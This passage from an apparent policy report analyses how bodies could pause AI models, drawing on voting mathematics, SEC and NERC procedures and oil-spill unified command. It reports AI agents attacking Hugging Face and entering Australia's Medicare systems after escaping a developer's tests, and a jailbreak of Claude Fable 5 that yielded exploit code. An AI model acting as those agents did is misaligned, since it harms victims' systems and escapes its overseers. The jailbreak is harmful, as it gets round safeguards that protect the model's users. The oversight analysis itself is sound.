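A single head takes six hours on average. With five people working at the same pace, the first finishes after an average of 6/5 hours, or 1.2. With four left, the second takes another 6/4 hours, and the third then takes another 6/3, so the average wait for three of the five is 1.2 + 1.5 + 2 = 4.7 hours. The fourth takes three hours more and the last another six, so unanimity takes an average of 13.7 hours.

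A quorum of three of the five members can therefore decide faster than a single head, because it doesn't have to wait for the two slowest. It is also less likely to be very late. After 12 hours, there is a 14 per cent chance that the head has still not decided, but only a 2 per cent chance that fewer than three members have finished. If all five had to finish, the chance of still waiting would be 52 per cent.

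The result depends on the members working in parallel. Five sign-offs in a row would take 30 hours in this example. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, found that a committee whose members judge in parallel loses the least to delay, and that a hierarchy, in which each level sees a proposal only after the level below has approved it, loses the most.

Discussion also adds to decision time. Sah and Stiglitz note that if each of *n* members needs time *r* to tell the others what she knows, a joint call takes *nr* and separate conversations take *nr*(*n* − 1). At 15 minutes each, five members need 75 minutes on a joint call or five hours in separate conversations. Even the joint call uses up nearly all the time the quorum saves compared with the head.

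### Missed pauses and needless ones

The same five people can also make mistakes, either by failing to pause a dangerous model or by pausing one that is not dangerous. Sah and Stiglitz studied the trade-off between these two kinds of error in organisations choosing which projects to approve, and their formula applies equally well to approving a pause. If each member independently backs a pause with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of *n* members back it is the sum, over *j* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *j*) *p*<sup>*j*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*j*</sup>, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*.

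Suppose a pause requires votes from three of a body's five members, and each member independently backs a needed pause with probability 0.8 and a needless one with probability 0.2. The chance that the body orders a needed pause is then 10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵, or about 94 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, since there is too little experience of pausing AI models to estimate them.

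| Votes needed to pause | Average wait for that many answers | Needed pauses ordered | Needless pauses ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 1.2 hours | Over 99.9% | 67% |
| Two of five | 2.7 hours | 99% | 26% |
| Three of five | 4.7 hours | 94% | 6% |
| Four of five | 7.7 hours | 74% | 0.7% |
| All five | 13.7 hours | 33% | 0.03% |
| Single head | 6 hours | 80% | 20% |

Three of five has better figures than a single head in every column, but the waits assume that every member who finishes says yes. Members who are wrong a fifth of the time will often disagree, and the committee then has to wait for a fourth or fifth answer. Reaching a majority for or against the pause takes 7.1 hours on average, about an hour longer than the head takes. On these numbers, the reason to prefer the quorum is its accuracy, and any advantage in speed is small at best.

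An integrated staff doesn't automatically match the figures for a head who decides alone, either. If an analyst, a team leader, a lawyer and the head must each approve a pause in turn, only 41 per cent of needed pauses are approved, and those approvals take an average of 24 hours. The earlier example avoids this by letting a deputy dissent but not veto.

The best threshold depends on how common real dangers are and how much harm each kind of error does. Sah and Stiglitz show that a simple majority is best if members are equally prone to both errors and approving every proposal would break even on average. AI alerts may be far from meeting these conditions. If one alert in ten is real, 1,000 alerts would lead to 94 needed pauses and 52 needless ones under the three-of-five rule, compared with 80 and 180 under the single head.

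With these inputs, each vote for a pause multiplies the odds that the danger is real by four, and each vote against divides them by four. If one alert in ten is real, the odds start at 1 to 9, and two votes for and three against lower them to 1 to 36. If a needed pause does 100 times as much good as a needless one does harm, two votes should be enough, because 100 is more than 36, but one vote should not, because the odds are then 1 to 576. If the good and the harm are equal, the committee should require four votes. A body could therefore reasonably use a low threshold for cutting off a model that is attacking a power grid and a higher one for delaying a product launch.

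### Shared information and shared interests

The committee's accuracy comes from members making different mistakes. If they all read the same faulty briefing, they will tend to make the same mistake. Suppose everyone follows the briefing in half of all cases, and the briefing is right 80 per cent of the time. The three-of-five rule then orders a pause in 87 per cent of cases that need one and in 13 per cent of cases that don't. If members always follow the briefing, the committee is no more accurate than one person and still has to collect three answers.

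Discussion can make this worse. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, warned that people who share information can also contaminate each other's judgement. But a member who knows why a test failed should tell the others. A simple compromise is for members to write down their own views before the call, and for at least one of them to see the raw evidence as well as the summary.

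Sah and Stiglitz assume that members want the same thing and differ only in judgement, which will often be false on an AI committee. If two of the five members always oppose a pause because it would cost their employers money, the other three must all vote for one, and the committee orders only 51 per cent of needed pauses. If the two work for rivals of the developer and always support a pause, only one more vote is needed, and the committee orders a pause in 49 per cent of the cases that don't need one. Two biased members out of five cause more errors than moving the threshold by one vote, which is a good reason for strict recusal rules.

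People may also behave differently depending on the rule. Sah points out that someone whose approval is final will usually apply a stricter standard than someone whose approval others will check. A member who could stop a model on her own would probably hesitate more than is assumed in the table, so the any-one rule would lead to fewer needless pauses but more failures to pause when needed.

### The SEC's deadlines

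Routine rule-making takes months. The SEC has to approve most new rules of self-regulatory organisations such as FINRA and the stock exchanges. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, the SEC has 45 days after a proposal is published to approve it, disapprove it or open proceedings. It can extend this by 45 days if it publishes its reasons or the organisation agrees. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. It can't approve a proposal in the first 30 days without good cause, so a decision normally takes about one to eight months.

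These deadlines do not cover drafting, which has no time limit. To keep the SEC from stalling by not publishing a proposal, Congress gave it 15 days after the organisation posts the proposal on its website to send it to the Federal Register, the government's official journal. If the SEC misses that deadline, the clock runs from the date of the website posting.

Fees, interpretations of existing rules and purely administrative changes take effect as soon as the organisation files them. An AI body could treat minor changes, such as a new format for incident reports, the same way.

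### Grid-reliability standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), on which Thomas models his committee of safety officers, is a less encouraging example. It is a self-regulatory organisation for the electric grid, under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. In October 2023 the Commission ordered NERC to write standards for solar, wind and battery plants, which connect to the grid through electronic inverters. It set deadlines for three batches in November of 2024, 2025 and 2026, allowing about one year for the first and three for the last.

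Henry, who works for the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, attributed the decision to overhaul the process for developing standards to trouble with the 2024 projects on inverters and on preparing plants for winter. In *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force*, Henry also cited a longer history of failing to keep up with cybersecurity and technology. Mitchell, writing for another regional body in *NERC Standard Modernization Effort Moves to Implementation Phase*, conceded that the process "can be lengthy" and struggles to keep pace with new risks.

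NERC also took a year to agree on the overhaul, before putting any of the changes into practice. Its board asked for the overhaul in February 2025, and a 13-member industry panel began work. The panel published options that July in NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), and the board accepted the panel's final recommendations in February 2026. According to Mitchell's *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*, the changes include setting priorities among standards twice a year.

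### The restrictions on Claude Fable 5

The US government's restrictions on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 show how fast a government can act without a joint body. Anthropic released the model on 9 June together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of cyber-defence partners. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

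The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after the release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no details of the security concern, and officials had presented their evidence only verbally. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

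Lifting the restrictions took six times as long as imposing them. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It removed the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

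Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes a fairly strong case that the pause was needless. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic benefits from this conclusion, and officials may have had intelligence they did not share. But Anthropic had already said on 12 June that other public models could do the same thing, and anyone with access to those models could have checked this main claim within a day or so.

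During the 18 days, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests), which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. If the danger was as small as Anthropic says, the company could have done this work with the model still available. By Anthropic's account, the government's order had no end date, so the pause continued by default while the two sides negotiated.

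A joint body with one cyber specialist from outside the government might have asked on the first evening whether other models could do the same. That would have taken a few hours. But if the bypass had unlocked Fable 5's full hacking abilities, the delay would have been dangerous, because the model was available to hundreds of millions of people.

### Whether industry-led bodies write rules faster

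Thomas argues that industry can write rules faster and more expertly than an agency because it has inside knowledge, though only under outside pressure. The Fable 5 episode supports both points. By 30 June Anthropic had outlined a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and was drafting the full framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

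- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different attacks it works for
- how much effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

The outline came together quickly, but the companies had just watched the government shut down the best model of a rival or partner. It was also a nonbinding draft. A binding rule would still have needed a supervisor's approval, and the SEC's deadlines suggest that approval could add months.

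NERC is evidence against the claim, because it has inside knowledge and a government supervisor but was still slow. This may be partly because the rules on inverters and winter preparation cost plant owners money. Another weakness, according to Thomas, is that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order NERC to propose a standard but can't impose consequences if the response is inadequate.

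None of these examples compares an agency and a private body writing the same rule, so they can't settle which is faster. Industry is probably faster at producing a first draft, especially of a technical rule it wants. I expect it to be no faster on rules its members don't want, unless the supervisor can credibly threaten to act.

### Delegated authority and automatic triggers

A body can shorten its slowest stages by settling some questions in advance, for example by delegating authority to one officer. When Congress rewrote the SEC's deadlines in 2010, the SEC's *Delegation of Authority to the Director of the Division of Trading and Markets* (2010) gave that director authority connected with the new review process. Staff now use such authority routinely. Notices published alongside the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2025) carry the division's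 name and the words "pursuant to delegated authority".

For AI, the limits might allow a duty officer to suspend one AI system for up to 48 hours, provided that she records her reasons and informs the board by the next morning. In the model above, she would take six hours on average and order a pause in 20 per cent of the cases that do not need one. With two officers on call, either of whom can act, the average wait falls to three hours. The share of cases paused rises to 96 per cent where a pause is needed, but also to 36 per cent where it is not. The officers should come from the permanent staff, because a secondee might treat her employer leniently and nobody would be able to outvote her.

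An automatic trigger removes most of the deliberation because the body agrees in advance what to do if a certain event occurs, such as a model reaching the internet from a sealed test environment. Similarly, Anthropic has promised to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

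The word "confirms" matters because it requires a judgement, which in this case the developer makes. A joint body would want its own staff to make that judgement, or to use triggers that require little judgement. Simple triggers miss dangers nobody thought of, but they can also prevent needless pauses. If weaker models could indeed do the same, the Fable 5 bypass would have scored low on the first of Anthropic's four criteria, so it probably would not have set off a trigger based on those criteria.

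### Orders that lapse and silence as consent

A short order that lapses unless a larger group ratifies it allows a fast start followed by a more careful review. For example, any one of five members could stop a model for 48 hours, but an extension would need three votes. If the members don't change their minds, nearly every needed pause starts quickly and 94 per cent continue beyond 48 hours. Of the needless pauses, 67 per cent start but only 6 per cent last that long. This works well if alerts are rare, but 900 false alerts would cause about 550 needless two-day stops, and a single duty officer would then be a better choice for the first step.

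A 72-hour limit on the Fable 5 order would have expired on the evening of Monday 15 June. Officials would have had a weekend to put their evidence in writing, and a joint body could have compared it with Anthropic's tests. If the evidence had been good, its members could have extended the order.

A temporary order could lapse while the model is still unsafe if the members can't agree or one group stays away to prevent a quorum. Allowing the head one short renewal would help, but unlimited renewals would let the head make the order permanent without a vote.

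Securities law also lets some rules take effect before a full review, but with the opposite default, since a rule stays in force unless the SEC suspends it. A fee change applies on filing, and an emergency rule can apply as soon as the SEC finds that investors or markets need it. The SEC has 60 days from the filing to suspend the change, as it did with new fees for an exchange data feed (SEC, 2021). If it does so, it must open proceedings to decide whether to approve the rule.

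Silence can also count as consent to a proposal that has not yet taken effect. Under the U.S. Code, a proposed rule counts as approved if the SEC misses its deadline. The SEC's *Notice of Deemed Approval of Various Proposed Rule Changes* (2025) lists 16 filings from 14 exchanges approved this way. They included rules on options tied to commodity trusts, which took effect between 24 October and 14 November, according to PRIA's *SEC Greenlights Multi-Exchange Data Center Fee Adjustments*, an automated summary. Most of that period fell within a federal government shutdown, which probably explains the missed deadlines.

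Treating an agency's silence as approval protects companies from an agency that never answers, and it is reasonable for fees or reporting formats. It would be a bad rule for releasing a dangerous model, because a developer could get approval by filing when the reviewers were overloaded or on furlough. But if silence counted as refusal, an understaffed body could block a release without giving a reason. For releases, if reviewers miss the deadline, the file could instead go to a named deputy or to the board, with a few days to give a written answer.

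## Who is in charge during an incident

An order to pause a model is of little use if the engineers who receive it are also taking instructions from their managers, the police and the company under attack. American oil-spill law addresses this problem through unified command, in which a federal officer makes the final decision if the organisations in charge disagree. Oil spills are a useful comparison for AI because the company responsible for a spill usually has to do much of the repair work itself.

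### Unified command at an oil spill

The rules are in the National Contingency Plan, a set of federal regulations. *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command* explains who does what. It is a staff draft from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up in 2010. Suppose a tanker leaks oil near the coast of Louisiana.

1. The person in charge of the tanker notifies the federal government immediately. Failing to do so is a crime, but prosecutors can't use the notification itself against the person who made it unless she lied.
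2. A federal on-scene coordinator takes charge. In coastal waters she is a Coast Guard officer, and on land she comes from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Coast Guard chooses its coordinators before any spill happens, and they oversee the local response plans.
3. The coordinator, a state official and a representative of the company agree on objectives for the next day or so, such as keeping oil out of a particular marsh.
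4. An operations chief turns the objectives into assignments. The crews may come from the company, its contractors, the state and the Coast Guard, but each crew has one supervisor.
5. If the three can't agree, the federal coordinator decides. She can let the company clean up under her supervision or direct the work herself. She must direct it if the spill is a substantial threat to public health or welfare.

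Unified command gives the company a seat because it knows its own equipment and has to pay for the clean-up. The company has a say in decisions, but it can't veto them as it could under a consensus rule. It also can't stop the work by refusing to pay, because officials can draw on a federal trust fund.

### What BP had and the government lacked

On 20 April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 workers on the rig, the Deepwater Horizon, which sank two days later. Oil flowed into the Gulf until 15 July.

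The wellhead was 5,000 feet underwater, so only remotely operated vehicles could reach it. BP controlled those vehicles and the ship traffic above them. It also had a practically unlimited budget and engineers who knew the well. A contractor recalled in the commission's *Stopping the Spill* that teams "bought the machine shop" if they needed something from it and couldn't jump the queue.

The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had at most five employees in Houston to oversee the effort to stop the leak. One of them worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half of the engineering meetings he was supposed to attend. When senior Interior Department officials asked two of the agency's staff what they would do if the government took over the effort, both said they would hire a major oil company.

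Government officials reviewed each operation at the wellhead in three stages. BP drafted a procedure, and officials in Houston helped to identify the hazards before approving it. The agency's regional director or his deputy then reviewed it, and the federal coordinator gave final approval. But these officials checked whether an operation was safe and within the rules, not whether it was likely to work.

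In early May, for example, BP lowered a 98-ton steel dome over the main leak. It had told the Interior Department that the chance of success was "Medium/High", although one of its executives later said its engineers had put the chance at 50 per cent at best. Experts elsewhere in the industry expected the dome to fail, and it did, because an icy mixture of gas and water clogged it before crews could put it in place. Officials had approved the operation without examining BP's plan for dealing with the ice.

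On 10 May Obama told Steven Chu, his energy secretary and a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, to form a government team of scientists. The team had no formal place in the unified command, and most of its members had to learn about deepwater wells first. Engineers from the national laboratories sat on the 18th floor of BP's headquarters while the regulators sat on the third, and one regulator worked there for more than two months without dealing with them. BP answered questions but didn't volunteer data, so officials had to know what to ask for.

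Substantial government oversight of the engineering began only in late May, about five weeks after the blowout. The Energy Department's team eventually had a veto over what BP did at the well. The coordinator had always had the legal power to overrule BP, but she couldn't use it well until she had people who could tell her when BP was wrong.

### The dispute over the flow rate

BP wanted to stop the leak, but it also had a reason to keep estimates of the leak's size low. The civil penalty could be $1,000 for every barrel spilled, or $3,000 if BP had been grossly negligent. At those rates, an extra 10,000 barrels a day over 87 days would add $870 million to the penalty, or about $2.6 billion in the case of gross negligence.

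The table lists some of the estimates that the commission's *The Amount and Fate of the Oil* compares, along with the government's later figure for early May.

| Date in 2010 | Who made or announced the estimate | Barrels of oil a day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Coast Guard and BP | Up to 1,000 |
| 27 April | John Amos of SkyTruth, which studies satellite images | 5,000 to 20,000 |
| 28 April | Coast Guard, citing government scientists | 5,000 |
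| 1 May | Ian MacDonald, an oceanographer | 26,500 |
| 19 May | Steven Wereley, a mechanical engineer | About 50,000 |
| August | Government scientists, looking back at early May | About 60,000 |

The official figure of 5,000 came from one government scientist's unsolicited one-page note. He called it a very rough estimate and left out one of the two leaks, because he was only trying to warn his superiors that the true rate was several times 1,000. Three outside scientists, including Wereley, had the right methods for estimating the flow but needed video from BP. When BP released 30 seconds of video of the main leak on 12 May, they produced much higher estimates within a day. The official figure nevertheless remained 5,000 until 27 May.

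It is less clear how much the low figures harmed the response. Coast Guard officers told the commission's staff that they had planned for the worst case anyway, and a federal judge later found no proof that BP's misstatements had delayed the capping of the well. But the figures did damage public trust, because people concluded that the government either didn't know how much oil was leaking or wasn't telling them.

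### The national incident commander

On 29 April the Coast Guard declared the country's first "spill of national significance". Within a day Admiral Thad Allen, the head of the Coast Guard, became national incident commander. The regulations contained little about the commander's powers, so Allen largely defined the job himself. He dealt with politicians, reporters and national supplies of equipment so that the commanders on the Gulf could concentrate on the oil.

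The U.S. Coast Guard's *National Incident Commander's Report* (2010), which Allen wrote, counts 17 directives that he issued to BP to stop the flow. His power to direct the company came with his post as head of the Coast Guard. After he gave up that post on 25 May, he could continue only because the homeland security secretary delegated the power to him separately. The federal coordinator kept the power to issue administrative orders protecting public health.

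Cabinet members also bypassed the plan. Under the plan, a regional team handled decisions about dispersants (chemicals that break up oil) and had approved some uses in advance, but the head of the EPA took over those decisions. Responders were then no longer sure who had authority. Cabinet members had not taken part in a national oil-spill exercise the month before the blowout, so many senior officials had never practised using the plan.

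The commission's staff concluded that the government had set up its command structure too slowly, partly because responders expected BP to bring the well under control. They also found that the standing teams of agencies had not played their intended role. *BP's Role*, a summary carried by the International Association of Drilling Contractors, describes BP and the government as "co-combatants" and notes that BP employees sometimes supervised Coast Guard members.

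In his report, Allen blames the trouble more on public and political misunderstanding of the law, which required BP to take part but did not put it in charge. But he was defending his own operation, and some of his officers told the commission's staff that they had been more like observers during BP's first attempts to stop the leak. In its final report, in January 2011, the commission recommended that the government keep its own experts in stopping blowouts and write separate procedures for the largest spills.

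### The Unified Coordination Group

The American arrangement for serious cyber incidents is looser. Under a 2016 presidential directive, a Unified Coordination Group brings together the agencies responding to an incident. The FBI leads the pursuit of the attackers, CISA leads help for victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads on intelligence. The directive doesn't change any agency's legal powers, so no member can overrule the others the way the coordinator can at an oil spill. A private company under attack normally runs its own response.

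In March 2021 hackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers, which tens of thousands of organisations used. The White House formed a Unified Coordination Group and, for the first time, invited private companies to take part. Microsoft produced a tool that let small organisations without security staff protect a server with one click. The White House later credited the companies' involvement with speeding up the tool's release.

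Including Microsoft in the group worked well partly because the company wanted its customers to be safe and could help them without admitting anything new. But the group couldn't order a server's owner to act. When many owners did not remove what the hackers had left behind, the FBI got a court's permission to remove it from hundreds of machines. The group also started late. A security researcher had told Microsoft about some of the flaws in early January, eight weeks before it released the fixes.

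The oil-spill model fits an escaped AI system better in one respect. Foreign hackers are usually out of reach, so a cyber response concentrates on their victims. But if a developer's own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) are attacking someone, the source is in a data centre whose operator can probably shut it off. None of the three lead agencies is specifically responsible for directing that operator. The FBI comes closest, but it may also have to investigate the company whose help it needs.

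### Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Outside reports followed on 26 August. The table shows what each arrangement could have changed if it had already been in place with the necessary powers.

| Period | Committee | Integrated staff | Unified command | Duty to report |
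|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July: the attack | Little, except through rules it had set earlier | Might have noticed the attack if it could watch OpenAI's systems | Nothing until somebody raised the alarm | Nothing until somebody knew |
| 14–16 July: before the disclosure | Little | Could have helped Hugging Face investigate | Could have started as soon as Hugging Face called | Could have brought the alarm forward if Hugging Face already knew |
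| 16–20 July: before OpenAI traced the source | Could have passed on the warning | Could have compared evidence from several companies | Could have told every developer to search its records | Little, unless it included a duty to search |
| 20 July–26 August: before the outside reports | Could have asked OpenAI for an account | Could have begun its own analysis at once | Could have supervised containment and preserved the evidence | Could have required a first account within days |

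Live monitoring is the only item in the table that might have shortened the attack. It would have required an integrated staff who had access to OpenAI's internal systems over a weekend and recognised the attack. An outside evaluator who read the records a week later could only have helped to explain it.

A unified command could have made the most difference between 16 and 20 July. Hugging Face had evidence of what the intruder had done on its servers, and OpenAI had records of what its agents had done. A federal coordinator could have brought the two together and asked the other developers to check their own records in case the agents belonged to one of them. This might have saved up to four days. The attack was already over, but until OpenAI found the source, outsiders could not be confident that the same agents were inactive elsewhere.

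From 20 July OpenAI knew that it was the source of the attack, and its interests began to differ from the public's. Any developer in this position wants to stop the harm, as BP did, but it may have less interest in finding out how many other systems its agents reached, or whether a similar model in another test could do the same. It might delete the agents and their working files at once, which would end the danger but destroy evidence. A coordinator could have ordered OpenAI to preserve its records and answer Hugging Face's questions before the longer investigation of causes began.

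The 37 days between 20 July and the outside reports are easier to defend, since a careful investigation takes time. But officials deciding whether other companies faced the same danger needed a provisional answer much sooner. An integrated staff could have given them one and corrected it later. A committee would have had to rely on OpenAI's own account or commission one from somebody else.

### Medicare, June to September 2026

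In the case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the access happened on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

At least 44 of those days passed before OpenAI knew. Neither a duty to report nor unified command would have helped during that time, because nobody had yet identified an incident to report or manage. The remedy for the delay is better monitoring. A committee could have required developers to review their agents' outside connections every week, and an integrated staff could have done some of the reviewing itself.

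The date in August when OpenAI found out matters a great deal for judging how quickly it told the government. If it found out on 1 August, it took 40 days, and if it found out on 31 August, it took ten. With a 72-hour deadline, the government would have heard one to five weeks sooner. A seat on a joint committee would have given OpenAI an easy way to raise the matter but would not have required it to, and only a legal duty would have made staying silent an offence.

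Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI had traced the source. In the Medicare case, the government learned of the intrusion from OpenAI. When a victim doesn't notice an intrusion, the developer's report may be the only way it finds out, which is the strongest argument for making reporting compulsory. The Super Intelligence Force has warned companies against late notification, but its warning doesn't set a deadline. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but its definition focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so it might not cover a case like the Medicare one.

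A good reporting rule would set a deadline that runs from when a company reasonably suspects that its system has entered somebody else's, and would accept an incomplete first report. If the deadline ran only from confirmation, a company could delay its report by investigating slowly. The oil-spill rule that protects the person who makes the notification would also be worth copying, because an engineer who discovers an intrusion is more likely to call the government if her call can't be used as evidence against her. The reporting rule would also need a threshold, because officials would soon stop reading reports if they received one for every blocked connection.

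The Medicare case also involved two countries. An American coordinator could require OpenAI to preserve its records, but she couldn't direct Australian officials or inspect their systems without permission. The owner of the affected system should have a place in the command, as the affected state does at an oil spill. Here, that owner would be a foreign government. Officials who haven't agreed on contacts and secure channels beforehand might spend the first day finding out whom to call.

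### The AI cybersecurity clearinghouse

A clearinghouse called Gold Eagle is the closest thing the United States has to a joint operation on AI and cyber security. In an executive order of 2 June, Trump told the Treasury to set it up with the National Security Agency and CISA, in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Its job is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, check that they are real, and help get them repaired in a sensible order.

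The White House announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). This was one day after the attack on Hugging Face ended and two days before Hugging Face disclosed it. The timing was a coincidence, and Gold Eagle would probably not have helped much, because it deals with software flaws rather than ongoing attacks by AI systems.

The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, and CISA, the Department of Homeland Security, the Pentagon and companies contribute to it, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Officials declined to name the companies. One official told reporters that a team of industry and government engineers was ranking and fixing vulnerabilities together, according to Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. This shared work resembles that of an integrated staff.

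Accounts of the membership differ slightly. Gold quoted the White House describing the participants as open-source software partners and critical infrastructure companies. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* added that developers of open-source AI models were taking part, citing Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Officials said they would also use Anthropic's Mythos, a closed model, and other models to look for flaws. None of these accounts mentions independent members with a say in which repairs come first.

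Gold Eagle has little power to compel action. It can tell a hospital that a flaw is urgent, but the hospital decides whether to install the fix. The June order also called for binding directives on cyber defence, but these apply to federal agencies, not private companies. The clearinghouse's published task does not authorize it to order a developer to stop a model or hand over records.

At the launch, officials said that Gold Eagle was already receiving reports and setting priorities for repairs. In August CISA and the Treasury launched software that screens reports and removes duplicates before passing suitable ones to CISA's existing disclosure system, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. This helps because AI tools can produce far more reports than people can read. But neither CyberScoop nor ExecutiveGov said how many flaws had been repaired,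 and without that figure readers could learn little about safety from the number of reports received.

Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to repair first. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in Obama's White House, told CyberScoop that some existing channels for sharing threat information could probably be duplicated for AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the administration has been working on an information-sharing centre for the AI industry. Such a centre could have circulated Hugging Face's warning to other developers, but would still have depended on them being willing to search and reply.

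CISA's position is another problem. It helps run Gold Eagle and leads assistance to victims under the 2016 directive, but Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* reported in October that it was absent from the public launch of the Super Intelligence Force. A month later, Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* cited experts who feared that, without CISA, the Force could struggle in its work with infrastructure operators. CISA may be more involved in private, but it and the Force should still settle who leads before an emergency. In 2010, two sets of rules gave Allen and the homeland security secretary nearly identical national roles, and Allen's report describes the resulting confusion.

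### When the company at fault has the controls

BP's control of the wellhead was a serious obstacle, but outsiders could still see the oil from satellites and estimate the leak from a short video. When agents escape from a developer's test, the victim may see only its own part of the attack, and most of the remaining evidence is in the developer's private records. Independent scientists therefore have no similar way to estimate the number of other victims.

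BP could also call on competitors such as Shell and Exxon, which helped in the first weeks. After the spill, four large oil companies set up a jointly funded system for containing future deepwater blowouts. A rival AI developer could search its own records or lend an expert, but it probably couldn't operate OpenAI's internal systems safely, and OpenAI would have good commercial reasons not to let it try.

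A legal power to overrule the company would therefore not be enough. An official might order a shutdown that cut off a hospital relying on the model, or that erased information the investigators needed. She might also approve whatever the company proposed, as the regulators did with BP's dome. To avoid both mistakes, an AI coordinator needs people who already know the developer's systems, such as embedded evaluators. But a company may be less willing to admit people who would help the government give it orders.

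The law already requires oil companies to name a "qualified individual" with full authority to start a clean-up. The commission's staff also raised the possibility, which they had not fully considered, that this person could be an independent outsider with power over the company's resources during a spill. An AI version would be an incident officer inside each developer who could cut off a system and assign engineers without asking the chief executive. The officer would already need to know the company well when an emergency began, and someone other than the company would have to control the officer's pay and dismissal.

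### The missing legal override

No US law gives anyone the power over an AI developer that the federal coordinator has over an oil company. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) notes that even compulsory approval before release would probably need an act of Congress. Developers can decline to join the federal program, but they can't stop the National Security Agency from labeling a model as "covered," according to Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The label doesn't give anyone the power to stop the model.

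Officials have used other powers instead. The export controls on Fable 5 led to a shutdown only indirectly. They would be a clumsy way to stop agents in a company's own test environment, and they don't require a developer to help a victim. A court can order a company to surrender evidence, but investigators first have to persuade a judge, usually by showing that a crime has probably taken place. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for emergency orders is an imminent catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face might well not have met it, and the Medicare case probably wouldn't have.

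A narrower power would be more useful for incidents of this size. Once a developer's system had entered somebody else's without permission, or there was good reason to suspect it, a coordinator chosen in advance could:

- cut off the system involved for a short, fixed time
- order the developer to preserve its records and show them to her staff
- require named engineers to be available day and night
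- bring in outside experts at the developer's expense

These powers resemble those a joint body might delegate to a duty officer, but they would have to come from a statute, because a body with voluntary membership can't bind a company that leaves. The coordinator should be a public official, as in an oil spill response, because she would be using the state's power over private property. Industry and independent members could write the response plans with her beforehand and work in her operations team.

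The main argument against such a power is that it could make companies slower to report. A developer that expects a federal officer to arrive within hours of its call may spend another week making sure the call is necessary. Oil companies have the same incentive to delay, but a spill is hard to hide and failing to report one is a crime. An AI intrusion can stay hidden for months, so the penalty for concealing one would have to be heavy, and the coordinator's powers would have to be limited enough that an honest company would still be willing to call her.

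## Who answers for the body's decisions

A coordinator who can cut off a developer's system may cut off the wrong one, or wait too long, and somebody then has to answer for the result. Mark Bovens, a Dutch political scientist, gave a widely used definition of accountability in 2007, in which a person has to explain her conduct to others, they can question her and judge the explanation, and she may then face consequences. All of these steps are required, so an official who publishes her reasons is not accountable if nobody can overrule, fine or dismiss her.

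### Blame in a committee and in a staff

Suppose a joint committee of nine clears a model by six votes to three, and the model then disables a hospital's computers. It will be hard to hold anyone responsible, a difficulty the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. The minutes may give one agreed reason, but the industry delegates may have followed instructions, the officials may have trusted the secretariat's paper, and an independent member may have trusted the developer's test results. If five votes were enough, each of the six can truthfully say that the committee would have cleared the model without her vote. Often only a member's home organisation can remove her, and it may have told her how to vote.

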